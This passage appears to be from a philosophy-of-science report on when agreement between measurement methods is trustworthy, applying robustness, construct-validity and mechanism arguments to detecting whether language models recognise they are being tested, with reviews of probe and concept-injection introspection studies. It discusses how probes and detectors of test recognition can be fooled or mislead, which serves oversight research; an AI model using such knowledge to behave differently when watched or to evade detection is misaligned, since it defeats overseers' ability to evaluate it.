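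In van Fraassen's view, Perrin gave the kinetic theory "empirical grounding", which requires that measurements can determine each quantity in the theory under some conditions, and that different methods give the same value. The theory had failed to meet this standard for most of a century. For example, it predicted a ratio of specific heats of about 1.67 for a gas of smooth, rigid spheres, but experiments gave 1.4. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell, one of the theory's founders, concluded that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis".

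Van Fraassen, using an idea from Clark Glymour, argues that agreement can have value even if every calculation assumes the theory, provided that the same measurements, interpreted with the same theory, could have refuted it. Suppose the theory is PV = RT, where R is an unknown constant. If P = 2, V = 3 and T = 30, then R must be 0.2. A second reading of P = 3, V = 1 and T = 15 also gives 0.2. But if the second temperature had been 11, no value of R would have fitted both readings. Perrin's results could have conflicted in the same way.

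This concession gives defenders of the agreement view most of what they need. If there were no molecules, the equations for grains and for electrolysis would be unrelated, and there would be no reason for them to yield the same number. Van Fraassen can reply that the match is just a law connecting visible phenomena. Perrin himself pointed out that setting two expressions for N equal eliminates N and leaves such a law, which in one case links the decay of radium to the jiggling of grains in water. But a physicist who accepted the law and declined to say why it holds would still agree that N has a definite value and that Perrin found it approximately, which is all that measuring N requires.

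Van Fraassen is right that the agreement didn't vindicate everything Perrin assumed. Perrin's value for N held up, but his models treated molecules as hard, perfectly elastic spheres. Physicists already had good evidence against that picture, and they later abandoned it.

The example also supports the agreement view less than people usually think. Each of Perrin's equations describes how molecules produce something visible, so each method included a rough account of how its instrument worked. Perrin showed that agreement can support a measurement when much of the target mechanism is unknown or wrongly described, but not that it can do so when nobody knows how the instruments work.

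### Robustness and its arithmetic

The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, generalised the idea. Scientists "triangulate" on a phenomenon by detecting it in several ways, and a result is robust if it holds across them. Schupbach reports that Wimsatt requires the methods to fail independently, so that learning that one has failed doesn't make it more likely that another has. If n such methods each fail with probability p, they all fail with probability p<sup>n</sup>, so three methods that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail once in a thousand.

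But p<sup>n</sup> is not the probability that a robust result is false. That also depends on how plausible the result was to begin with. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.30 probability that a model recognised a test in a given transcript. She has a method that gives a positive reading in 80% of cases where the model did recognise the test and in 20% of cases where it did not. By Bayes' theorem, after one positive reading the probability is

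(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

Now suppose she adds a second method with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first method's. Both give positive readings with probability 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 if the model recognised the test, and 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 if it did not. After two positive readings the probability is

(0.30 × 0.64) / (0.30 × 0.64 + 0.70 × 0.04) = 0.192 / 0.220 ≈ 0.87.

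Next, suppose that the two readings have a correlation of 0.8 among the cases where the model recognised the test, and also among the cases where it did not. For two yes-or-no readings that are each positive with probability p, and whose correlation is ρ, the probability that both are positive is p<sup>2</sup> + ρp(1 − p). This is 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.768 if the model recognised the test and 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.168 if it did not. The probability after two positive readings is now

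(0.30 × 0.768) / (0.30 × 0.768 + 0.70 × 0.168) = 0.2304 / 0.3480 ≈ 0.66.

| Readings | Probability if the model recognised the test | Probability if it did not | Resulting probability that it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Two positives, independent errors | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Two positives, errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.768 | 0.168 | 0.66 |

The second method raises the probability by 24 percentage points if its errors are independent, but only by about 3 if they are strongly correlated. A correlation of 0.8 has the same effect as a second method that copies the first method's result in 80% of cases and works independently in the rest.

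Adding more methods of this kind doesn't help. With ten methods that all give one shared reading in 80% of cases and work independently in the other 20%, the probability after ten positive readings is about 0.64, slightly lower than with two methods. Ten imperfect methods working independently would rarely all agree, so when all ten do agree, they are probably sharing a reading.

### Agreement about the wrong property

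Two methods with independent errors can still agree because both measure something other than what the researcher intends. Psychologists faced this problem in tests of personality and ability. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two properties by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describes the matrix as partly an attempt to give researchers something practical, since the earlier idea of a nomological network, a web of expected relations between a construct and other things, came without a method for applying it.

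Suppose researchers want to measure whether a model recognises tests and whether it represents the stakes as high. They score the same few hundred transcripts on both properties, once by questioning the model and once with probes. The invented matrix below shows how the four sets of scores might correlate.

| | Tests, by question | Stakes, by question | Tests, by probe | Stakes, by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
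| **Tests, by question** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Stakes, by question** | 0.45 | (0.85) | | |
| **Tests, by probe** | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.90) | |
| **Stakes, by probe** | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.40 | (0.85) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure is. According to Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*, they should be among the highest in the table, because a measure that gives erratic readings can't agree well with any other.

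The correlations of 0.60 and 0.55 are between different methods of measuring the same property, so they are evidence of convergent validity, which means that such methods agree. But they need to be clearly higher than the correlations between different properties measured by different methods, which here are 0.25 and 0.20. That difference is evidence of discriminant validity, which means that a method aimed at one property doesn't merely track another.

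Different properties measured by the same method correlate at 0.45 and 0.40, compared with 0.25 and 0.20. The excess comes from the method. For instance, a model that tends to say yes will say yes to both questions. Parents rating their own children can produce a similar effect if a generally good impression raises every rating. In this matrix the method has a real effect, but a smaller one than the property, since 0.60 and 0.55 are higher than 0.45 and 0.40.

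If 0.25 and 0.20 were both 0.55 and the other figures stayed the same, the two measures of test recognition would still agree at 0.60. A paper that reported only that figure would look just as good. But the model's answers about tests would agree almost as well with the probe for stakes. Perhaps all four measures track high stakes, or perhaps tests and high stakes nearly always occur together in these transcripts. To find out which, the researchers would need low-stakes tests and high-stakes real tasks.

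The matrix can't reveal whether two measurements agree because they share the same errors. If the researchers had trained the probe for tests on the model's own answers about tests, the probe would have learned to repeat the model's mistakes. This would raise the 0.60 and leave most of the other figures unchanged, so the matrix would look better than it should. Campbell and Fiske's method assumes that the researcher has already chosen sufficiently different methods, which leaves open how to tell whether they are different enough.

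### Why independence is hard to establish

People often judge independence by whether methods use different materials or theories. Light microscopes and electron microscopes rely on different physics, so a structure that shows up in both is probably real. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence and argue that it isn't enough. The arithmetic above requires conditional probabilistic independence, which means that once we know whether the property is present, learning one reading doesn't change the probability of the other.

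Two accurate methods will usually agree because both respond to the property, so their readings can be correlated when cases with and without the property are pooled. In the worked example, each method gives a positive reading 38% of the time. If the methods were unconditionally independent, both would give positive readings only about 14% of the time, but they do so 22% of the time.

Stegenga and Menon use an invented murder to show that evidence can be ontically independent without being probabilistically independent. Half of the suspects come from La Jolla. The detective finds a blond hair and type A blood, both from the murderer. The two clues are ontically independent in that testing hair and testing blood involve quite different techniques. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, while both figures are 40% among the other suspects. Either clue alone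 raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and don't claim that such cases are common.

A more ordinary danger is that the measurements share a source of error. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists believed they had found a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. The microbiologist Philip Fitz-James saw it with electron and light microscopes, after preserving the bacteria in several ways, and he also reported it in living cells. Others purified mesosomes and tried to work out their function. Most biologists now think mesosomes were an artefact of preparing the samples. According to Stegenga and Menon, the apparently varied evidence depended on a shared preparation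 technique.

A conclusion can be true even if all the evidence for it shares a weakness. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues gave six lines of evidence that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacteria into another. The evidence included chemical composition, molecular weight, absorption of ultraviolet light and the effects of various enzymes. Critics pointed out that all six lines relied on the same purified sample, which might have contained up to 5% undetected protein. Avery turned out to be right, but the criticism was fair because the six results, which ruled out many mistakes about the sample, couldn't rule out a mistake in preparing it.

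Stegenga (2009) adds in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* that researchers often calibrate a new technique against an old one, so the two agree partly by design. The problem is familiar with AI models, where a probe and a language-model judge may agree because both were trained on the same labels.

### When methods disagree

Stegenga thinks the larger problem is that different methods usually don't agree. Historians and philosophers remember successes like Perrin's, so they overestimate how often evidence converges. His example is a dispute about how influenza spreads. Clinicians mostly believed it spreads by contact, because outbreaks rarely covered long distances and nurses seldom caught it unless they had cared closely for a patient. Some virologists thought it could also travel through the air. They cited mathematical models, animal studies with mixed results, and an outbreak on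 a grounded aeroplane.

Which masks hospitals should buy depended on how the disease spread. In 2007 the UK Department of Health decided that the "balance of evidence" favoured transmission by contact and large droplets, but according to Stegenga it had no principled way to weigh the evidence. He calls robustness "worse than useless" in such cases, because having several kinds of evidence created the problem.

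Bayes' theorem gives a rule for weighing methods whose error rates are known. Suppose a method with 95% true positives and 5% false positives gives a positive reading, while an independent one with rates of 80% and 20% gives a negative one. The positive reading multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and the negative reading multiplies them by 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Together they raise prior odds of 3 to 7 to about 2 to 1, a probability of about 0.67. Stegenga is right that there was no usable rule for the influenza evidence, but the reason was that nobody knew how often an outbreak on one aeroplane would mislead people about the usual route of infection.

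*Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) replies to Stegenga with examples from clinical research and treats robustness as an aim of inquiry, which seems a better way to think about disagreement. When two methods conflict, at least one of them is wrong or they are measuring different things, and researchers can try to find out which. If they used only one method and it was wrong, they might not notice.

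### One good method or many poor ones

The philosopher Robert Hudson doubts that scientists rely on agreement as much as philosophers suppose. Stegenga and Menon report his view that biologists changed their minds about mesosomes because they came to trust one method more than the others. He calls this "reliable process reasoning".

The arithmetic partly supports Hudson. A positive result from a single method with 95% true positives and 5% false positives raises the researcher's probability from 0.30 to 0.89, slightly higher than positive results from two independent methods, each with rates of 80% and 20%. With poor methods, at 60% and 40%, it takes eight independent positive results to beat the one good method, and eight such methods are unlikely to be independent in practice.

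However, researchers first have to show that the better method is reliable. Regnault had to vary the glass and the density of the air before anyone had reason to prefer air thermometers. The philosopher Sylvia Culp reads the mesosome case in the opposite way from Hudson. On her account, as Schupbach summarises it, experiments exposed mesosomes as an artefact by showing that they appeared with some methods of preparation and not with others, which is a failure of robustness. Both accounts can be partly right. Biologists may have trusted the newer methods more, and one reason to distrust the older ones was that their results depended on how people used them.

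### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach argues that looking for independence is a mistake, because many of the best examples of robust results don't have it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains of the plant *Clarkia pulchella* moved when suspended in water. He saw the same motion in pollen from other plants, then in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. These experiments shared almost everything, including the water and the microscope. If stray currents had caused the motion in one, they could easily have caused it in the others. The series of experiments was still informative, even though the results were far from independent.

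According to Schupbach, the new experiments were valuable because each ruled out a rival explanation. If the shape of *Clarkia* pollen caused the motion, other pollen should have stayed still. If a vital force in living matter caused it, powdered rock should have stayed still. A new method is different enough if we would expect the same result again under the favoured explanation and a different result under some surviving rival, however similar the methods are in other respects.

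Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that after the first experiments a scientist gives a probability of 0.5 to movement within the fluid, 0.3 to a vital force and 0.2 to everything else, including explanations that nobody has thought of. Powdered rock then shows the same motion. This was almost certain if the fluid causes it and almost impossible if a vital force does. If it had a probability of one half given everything else, the probability of the fluid explanation rises to

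0.5 / (0.5 + 0 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.83.

An experiment with another kind of pollen, even under a different microscope, would have changed very little and would not have ruled out a vital force.

Schupbach's account also explains the failures. The evidence for mesosomes ruled out many explanations, such as a fault in one kind of microscope, but did not rule out an important one. Avery's six results didn't distinguish between DNA and a trace of protein that survived purification. Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that the account has limits when the methods are theoretical models, but it applies more straightforwardly to experiments.

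Its main weakness is that the true explanation may be one nobody has thought of. If the unknown alternatives in the example would also have made the rock dust move, the probability of the fluid explanation would have risen only to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71, and further experiments like it could not raise it further. Claims that two methods are independent have the same weakness, because nobody can check whether the methods share a source of error nobody has thought of.

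Schupbach is right about how to choose the next experiment, but independence still affects how strong the resulting evidence is. When two measurements have correlated errors, it is usually because some rival explanation would produce both readings. Ruling out that explanation is one way to reduce the correlation.

### Whether independence can be judged without mechanism

Researchers can sometimes measure how correlated two methods' errors are without knowing anything about how the methods work. They can run both methods on a thousand cases known to have the property and a thousand known to lack it, and count how often both are wrong on the same case. This is the best argument for the agreement view in its pure form. But it requires ground truth, and the result may not apply to other kinds of cases. Two detectors could make unrelated mistakes on short, artificial prompts but the same mistake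 on long transcripts from real use.

If three yes-or-no methods have independent errors, statisticians can usually use the pattern of their agreements to estimate, without ground truth, how common a property is and how often each method errs. There are seven unknowns to estimate: one frequency, three true-positive rates and three false-positive rates. Three methods produce eight possible patterns of readings, but the frequencies of those patterns must add up to 1, so only seven are free to vary. Estimating the unknowns uses all seven and leaves none to test whether the errors are independent. More methods make some tests possible, but an error that all of them share can't be distinguished from the property itself.

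In most other cases, judging whether measurements are independent requires some knowledge of how the instruments work. We need to know what besides the property could produce each reading, and whether the same thing could produce the others. Even very partial knowledge can be enough. Brown had no idea why his grains moved, but he could choose his next experiment because he knew that pollen comes from living plants and rock does not. The biologists who believed in mesosomes knew a great deal about microscopes, but too little about how the chemicals they used affected bacteria.

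The agreement view therefore needs an amendment, because agreement alone can't establish that instruments are sufficiently independent. Independence is usually a claim about how the instruments can fail. Supporting that claim doesn't require knowing the target mechanism, which Brown and Perrin did without. But for instruments that read a model's activations, ruling out rival explanations often means finding out what else the model might be representing.

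## Mechanistic explanation and the case for requiring it

To meet the mechanism requirement, researchers have to know more than how their instruments can fail. How much more depends on what counts as a mechanism and how much of it they have to describe.

### What a mechanism is

Most philosophers of science start from a definition in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. A mechanism consists of entities and activities, organised so that they regularly take a system from some starting conditions to some end result. One of their examples is how a nerve cell signals to its neighbour. A change in voltage reaches the end of the cell and lets calcium in, the calcium makes small packets release a chemical into the gap between the cells, and the chemical binds to receptors on the other side. Someone doesn't know this mechanism if they know only that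 signals in the second cell usually follow signals in the first, or if they can list the parts but not the order in which they act.

Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) adds a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and activating the whole should change what the part does. Calcium passes this test because blocking it stops the signal, and stimulating the cell makes calcium flow in.

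Craver also distinguishes explanations from equations that merely fit the data. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that predict very accurately how the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane changes when the cell fires. The equations describe how easily sodium and potassium cross the membrane, but biologists only later discovered the channels that let them through. Craver considers the equations at most a sketch of an explanation.

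This episode is awkward for the mechanism requirement, because Hodgkin and Huxley measured how easily the ions crossed without understanding the process, and their measurements held up. They did understand their instrument, a circuit that kept the voltage steady and recorded how much current this took.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a stricter definition for neural networks, with four conditions. A mechanistic explanation must be model-level, explaining the network itself and not the surrounding system of prompts, sampling and tools. It must be ontic, referring to things that are really in the network rather than to convenient fictions. It must be causal-mechanistic, giving a continuous chain from cause to effect, and it must be falsifiable.

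They also want an explanation to be faithful in the demanding sense that the intermediate values it gives for each layer should closely match the activations the network computes. Two programs can sort a list into the same order by different methods, so an explanation of one would predict the other's output without being faithful to it.

These conditions exclude some cases that matter for safety. For example, a model may conclude, over several pages of written reasoning, that it is being tested. It does so partly by generating text and reading it back, so explaining the network alone may not be enough, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept.

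They also think the right amount of detail depends on what the explanation is for. A guarantee about a model's behaviour requires a more precise explanation than a crude intervention does. That seems right about explanation, but it makes mechanism a strange threshold for objectivity, because whether a researcher had objectively measured a property would depend on what she planned to do with the result.

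### Three demands

People who ask for a mechanism may want any of three things, some much harder to provide than others. For example, a probe might be meant to detect whether a model recognises a test.

- **Causal reading:** the model's recognition causes the probe's score, so the score would have been different if the model had not recognised the test.
- **Causal role:** the state that the probe reads affects what the model does, so changing the state changes the behaviour.
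- **Known parts:** researchers can say which components produce the state or the reading, in what order they act, and how they are organised.

A probe can satisfy causal reading without causal role if it reads something the model never uses. Conversely, steering along a probe's direction may change behaviour even though the probe's scores on ordinary transcripts respond to something else. A mechanistic explanation of both the probe and its target would establish causal reading and causal role, but it takes far more work than establishing either one alone.

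### The argument

The best case for the requirement combines a view about what measurement is with two claims about what mechanisms provide.

1. An instrument measures a property only if the property exists and variation in it causes variation in the readings.
2. Only a mechanism can show that variation in the property causes variation in the readings.
3. Without a mechanism, nothing justifies trusting the instrument in new conditions.

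If 1 and 2 are true, no claim about what a model represents has adequate support as a measurement until somebody finds a mechanism. The claim about new conditions is another reason to want one, since researchers test models to learn how they will behave in deployment.

### Must the property cause the reading?

The view of measurement comes from a dispute in psychology. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl asked how to validate a test for something like anxiety, which nobody can check directly. They proposed using a nomological network, a theory of how anxiety relates to other things. For example, anxiety might rise before exams and fall with sedatives. A test gains support when its scores match these predictions. They held that the network also gives the word "anxiety" its scientific meaning.

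Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden reject this in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other measures are at most evidence of validity. They also doubt that psychology has theories precise enough to form the networks that Cronbach and Meehl describe. They would rather researchers studied how the attribute affects people's answers.

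An oven shows why the direction of causation matters. The position of the dial correlates with the temperature inside, how fast food cooks and the electricity bill, which is the pattern of associations we would expect from a measure of temperature. But the dial controls the heat and does not respond to it, so it will still point to 200°C if the heating element breaks.

A probe for evaluation awareness can have the same fault. If researchers train it on prompts that announce a test, it may learn to detect the announcement rather than the model's recognition of the test. The announcement usually leads to that recognition, but such a probe will be wrong whenever the model overlooks the announcement.

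A defender of Cronbach and Meehl could rightly say that a good network would include what happens when the element breaks. But such a network would succeed because it distinguishes causes from effects, which is what Borsboom and colleagues want.

*Repositioning Construct Validity Theory*, an article in Perspectives on Psychological Science, recommends giving up nomological networks and instead evaluating theories by how well they explain the evidence. A causal claim could then be accepted as part of the best explanation, even if nobody had traced every causal step.

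The causal view of measurement seems right, but it supports only the causal reading. It concerns what makes a test valid, not what anyone has to know. A thermometer can respond to temperature whether or not its owner understands why. To get from this view to the mechanism requirement, one must also claim that only a mechanism can show what causes a test's results.

### Can only a mechanism show causation?

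Philosophers of medicine have argued about a similar claim. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a cause takes both evidence that it makes a difference to how often the effect occurs and evidence of a mechanism linking the two. A correlation without a known mechanism might be due to something that causes both, and a known mechanism might make no overall difference because some other process cancels its effect.

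Medicine has examples of plausible mechanisms that misled doctors. Patients who have irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Critics of the Russo-Williamson thesis, such as Jeremy Howick, use cases like this to argue that reasoning from mechanisms deserves less weight than good trials. The case doesn't refute the thesis, which requires both kinds of evidence, but it suggests that trusting a plausible circuit without testing its effects is risky.

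Ignaz Semmelweis's case is a better counterexample. In 1847 he made doctors at a maternity clinic in Vienna wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate among the mothers fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Semmelweis blamed particles from corpses, but he couldn't say how they caused the disease, and many doctors rejected his conclusion. Their rejection shows only that they required a mechanism, and they were wrong to do so, though defenders of the thesis sometimes cite it as a sign that medicine requires one.

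Williamson and others now defend a weaker version, in which researchers need evidence that some mechanism links cause and effect but needn't know its details. A good trial can provide some of that evidence. This version is much more plausible, but it no longer supports requiring researchers to know the mechanism's parts. Knowing that some mechanism leads from recognition to a probe's score adds little to knowing that the recognition causes the score.

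Neural networks also allow much better experiments than medicine does. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers can observe every activation exactly, change any of them and repeat an experiment perfectly. They can run one model on one prompt with and without a change, so they know the change caused any difference in the output. A doctor can never see how the same patient would have done on the other treatment.

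Researchers who change a direction in a model's activations may not know what they changed. A direction meant to represent "this is a test" might also represent suspicion or formality, or changing it might just disturb the network. The experiment shows that something about the direction caused the output, but not which property did. Researchers could find out by identifying the parts of the mechanism that produces the output, or by running further experiments that vary the rival properties separately.

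### Extrapolation

Knowing a mechanism can help people extrapolate. Aflatoxin, a poison that some moulds produce, causes liver cancer in rats but does much less harm to mice. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel describes how toxicologists compared the way the livers of different species process the poison, and concluded that the rat was a better guide than the mouse to its effects on humans.

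Steel also describes a problem with this, the extrapolator's circle. We can use a mechanism found in rats to draw conclusions about humans only if the human mechanism is similar. But if we have to study the whole process in humans to find that out, we no longer need the rats. His solution is to compare only the stages where the species are likely to differ. That takes some knowledge of the mechanism, but much less than a full account.

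People also extrapolate successfully without knowing the mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and thermometers were useful before there was an accepted theory of heat. In both cases, people had experience under many conditions and some reason to think the next one would be similar. Knowing the mechanism is therefore not the only justification for extrapolating.

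That claim is closer to the truth for evaluation awareness, because tests, however varied, don't include real deployment. Knowing what a detector responds to would help researchers predict where it will fail in deployment. This is the best reason to want at least part of a mechanism, although researchers would still have to check that the relevant part works the same way there.

### Reports of injected concepts

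Learning about a mechanism can change what people think a measurement measures, as in work on introspection in language models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked whether models can report on their own internal states. A model can describe its states plausibly even if they have no effect on what it says, so Lindsey created the states himself. For each of 50 words, he recorded the model's activations on a prompt asking about the word and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the resulting direction to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

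A trial counted as a success if the model said it detected a thought, did so before mentioning the word, named the concept correctly and stayed coherent. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

The contrast between 20% and zero is good evidence that the injections caused the reports, and Lindsey obtained it without claiming to know the mechanism. This is a counterexample to the claim that only a mechanism can show causation. His result did not settle which property of the injection the reports measure. The model might have detected the particular concept, or it might have noticed something odd and worked out the concept another way.

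In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured separately how often a model notices a concept injected into its activations and how often it names that concept correctly. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported a thought in up to 53.9% of coherent responses but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened, but not what. They think correct names come from the injection itself, because a model with "bread" added to its activations tends to talk about bread.

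The "apple" answers are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they come only from trials in which the model failed to name the concept. A mechanism that identified the concept on some trials and got no information about it on the others could produce just as many "apple" answers.

Experiments that affect detection and naming unequally are more convincing. In one, the researchers replaced the model's earlier reply of "Ok" with the concept word. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8% at one layer, while detection never rose by more than 11.4 percentage points at any layer. In another, they stopped injecting before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injections were in the later half of the network. With injections in layers 20 to 40, however, mentions did not fall significantly. Those layers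 include the ones where Lederman and Mahowald find detection most credible, so their account of naming has less support there.

Their controls also suggest that some of the "yes" answers did not reflect detection. In one setting, Qwen under injection answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent responses it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it affirmed either of these claims, but the injections clearly made it more likely to agree with strange claims.

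Lederman and Mahowald are now less confident in another of their own interpretations. At some layers, an injected model reported injections in itself much more often than in another model, which they first took as evidence that it had direct access to its own states. But the prompt about the other model was long, and they later found that the model also gave few positive answers about itself when the prompt was long. With short prompts, a smaller gap often remained.

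Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the circuit in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what a network component computes. They found "gate" features in the later layers that push the model to answer "No". An injection activates many "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "Yes". Different concepts activate different carriers, but they act on the same set of gates.

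To test this account, they injected concepts while resetting the leading gates to their values without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. To measure naming separately, they began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought and let the model fill in the concept. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming by less, from 57.7% to 46.2%.

This contrast results partly from how they chose the gates. They picked the features that most favoured "No" over "Yes", and one would expect such features to affect a yes-or-no answer more than a name. But this choice can't explain the whole contrast, because removing the features that most favoured "Yes" made no meaningful difference. Separate mechanisms for detection and naming would also explain why detection worked best with injections in the middle layers, while naming improved as injections moved towards the later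 layers.

If the account is right, a "Yes" from Gemma indicates a disturbance in any of many directions, not awareness of a particular thought. A "No" indicates very little, because it is the model's default answer. The unmodified model detected only 10.8% of weaker injections. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8%, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%.

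Lederman and Mahowald had already separated noticing an injected concept from naming it, mostly through experiments on prompts and injections. Their work gave reason to doubt the obvious reading of Lindsey's result even without the circuit. The circuit strengthened the evidence for this separation and helps explain why the model so often says "No".

But it doesn't explain detection in terms of known parts, because there are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers and removing the leading ones reduced detection only modestly. Zou, Sun and colleagues also object in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026) that a transcoder is trained separately to approximate the model, so its features may not match the model's own computation.

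Zou and colleagues looked instead at attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They asked three smaller models which of ten positions had received an injection, if any. When there was an injection, the models identified the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. Groups of 32 heads affected whether a model reported a position, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it reported.

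By contrast, Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much in Gemma 3 27B. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) found that disabling heads made almost no difference in a Gemma 2 model trained to detect steering. The models and tasks differ, so all three findings could be correct. The two circuit studies identify different components as important, but both found that the components that determine whether a model reports an injection differ from those that determine what it says about the injection. Researchers can rely on that separation before they know which study's list of components is better, so measurement does not require knowing the components first.

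### Whether the demand can be met

Some critics think it is unrealistic to require that large models be explained in terms of known parts. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking molecules. A large model takes up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp is perhaps a paragraph long. Reducing the model to a paragraph leaves out rare cases, where risks often arise.

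They also think the field has a poor record. One popular method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly explained a classifier's decision, but the highlighted parts barely changed when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values. Google DeepMind spent months finding the components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components did worse, so they were at best part of the explanation.

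The argument from size is weak here because validating a measurement doesn't require summarising the whole model. The account of Gemma's gates fits in a paragraph and leaves out nearly everything else the model does, but we can still use it to interpret a "No". The argument about rare cases is more serious, because the main reason to want a mechanism is to extrapolate, and a simplified mechanism is likely to fail on unusual inputs.

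Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to control behaviour, for example to make models more honest. In this report's terms, they would accept causal role as enough. But researchers would still have to show that a pattern represents honesty and not, say, a cautious tone, which is much of the difficulty.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that networks are much easier to read than people thought. One of his examples is a neuron in an early image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had treated it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. But the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, so Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks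 Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. (A pole is apparently either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation.) An OpenAI project he led in 2023 had interpreted only about 2% of neurons. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns against reading this as a jump from 2% to 90% on the same scale.

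The 2023 figure came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that same model, compared with 1.7% of its neurons in 2023. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the change. A looser standard for what counts as one meaning could explain part of it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose and that several of his examples still look like mixtures.

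Even if the 90% figure is right, it may not be enough for understanding whole circuits. If a circuit depends on 20 neuron poles, and each independently has a 90% chance of having one main job, the chance that all 20 do is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. Researchers may be able to understand a circuit without understanding every neuron in it, but they would need a reason to think that the ones they can't interpret don't matter.

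Nanda also worries about how neurons are organised. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. On Machamer, Darden and Craver's definition, a list of what each part responds to isn't yet a mechanism. A good test of Cammarata's labels would be whether someone who hasn't seen a circuit in action can use them to predict what it will do on unusual inputs.

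## Representation

Knowing what a neuron responds to tells us what information it carries, but not what the network represents. Trees in seasonal climates usually add one ring a year, so a forester can work out a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree responds to how many there are. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses tree rings as an example of information without representation. A state represents something only if a system also uses that state in a way that depends on what it is about.

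Representations can also be wrong, as when a map puts a bridge in the wrong place. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes representations from information, which in its terminology is always true. If a drought stops a tree from adding a ring for a year, a forester who counts the rings will get the tree's age wrong, but the error is in the forester's inference, not in the rings.

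Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) that machine-learning researchers often call any activation a "representation". In that sense, a model trivially has representations, and saying so explains nothing about what the model does.

### Representing a property

Harding wants a stricter sense, in which a model's representations help to explain its successes and failures. She suggests that a pattern of activations represents a property, relative to a task, if it meets three conditions:

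- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
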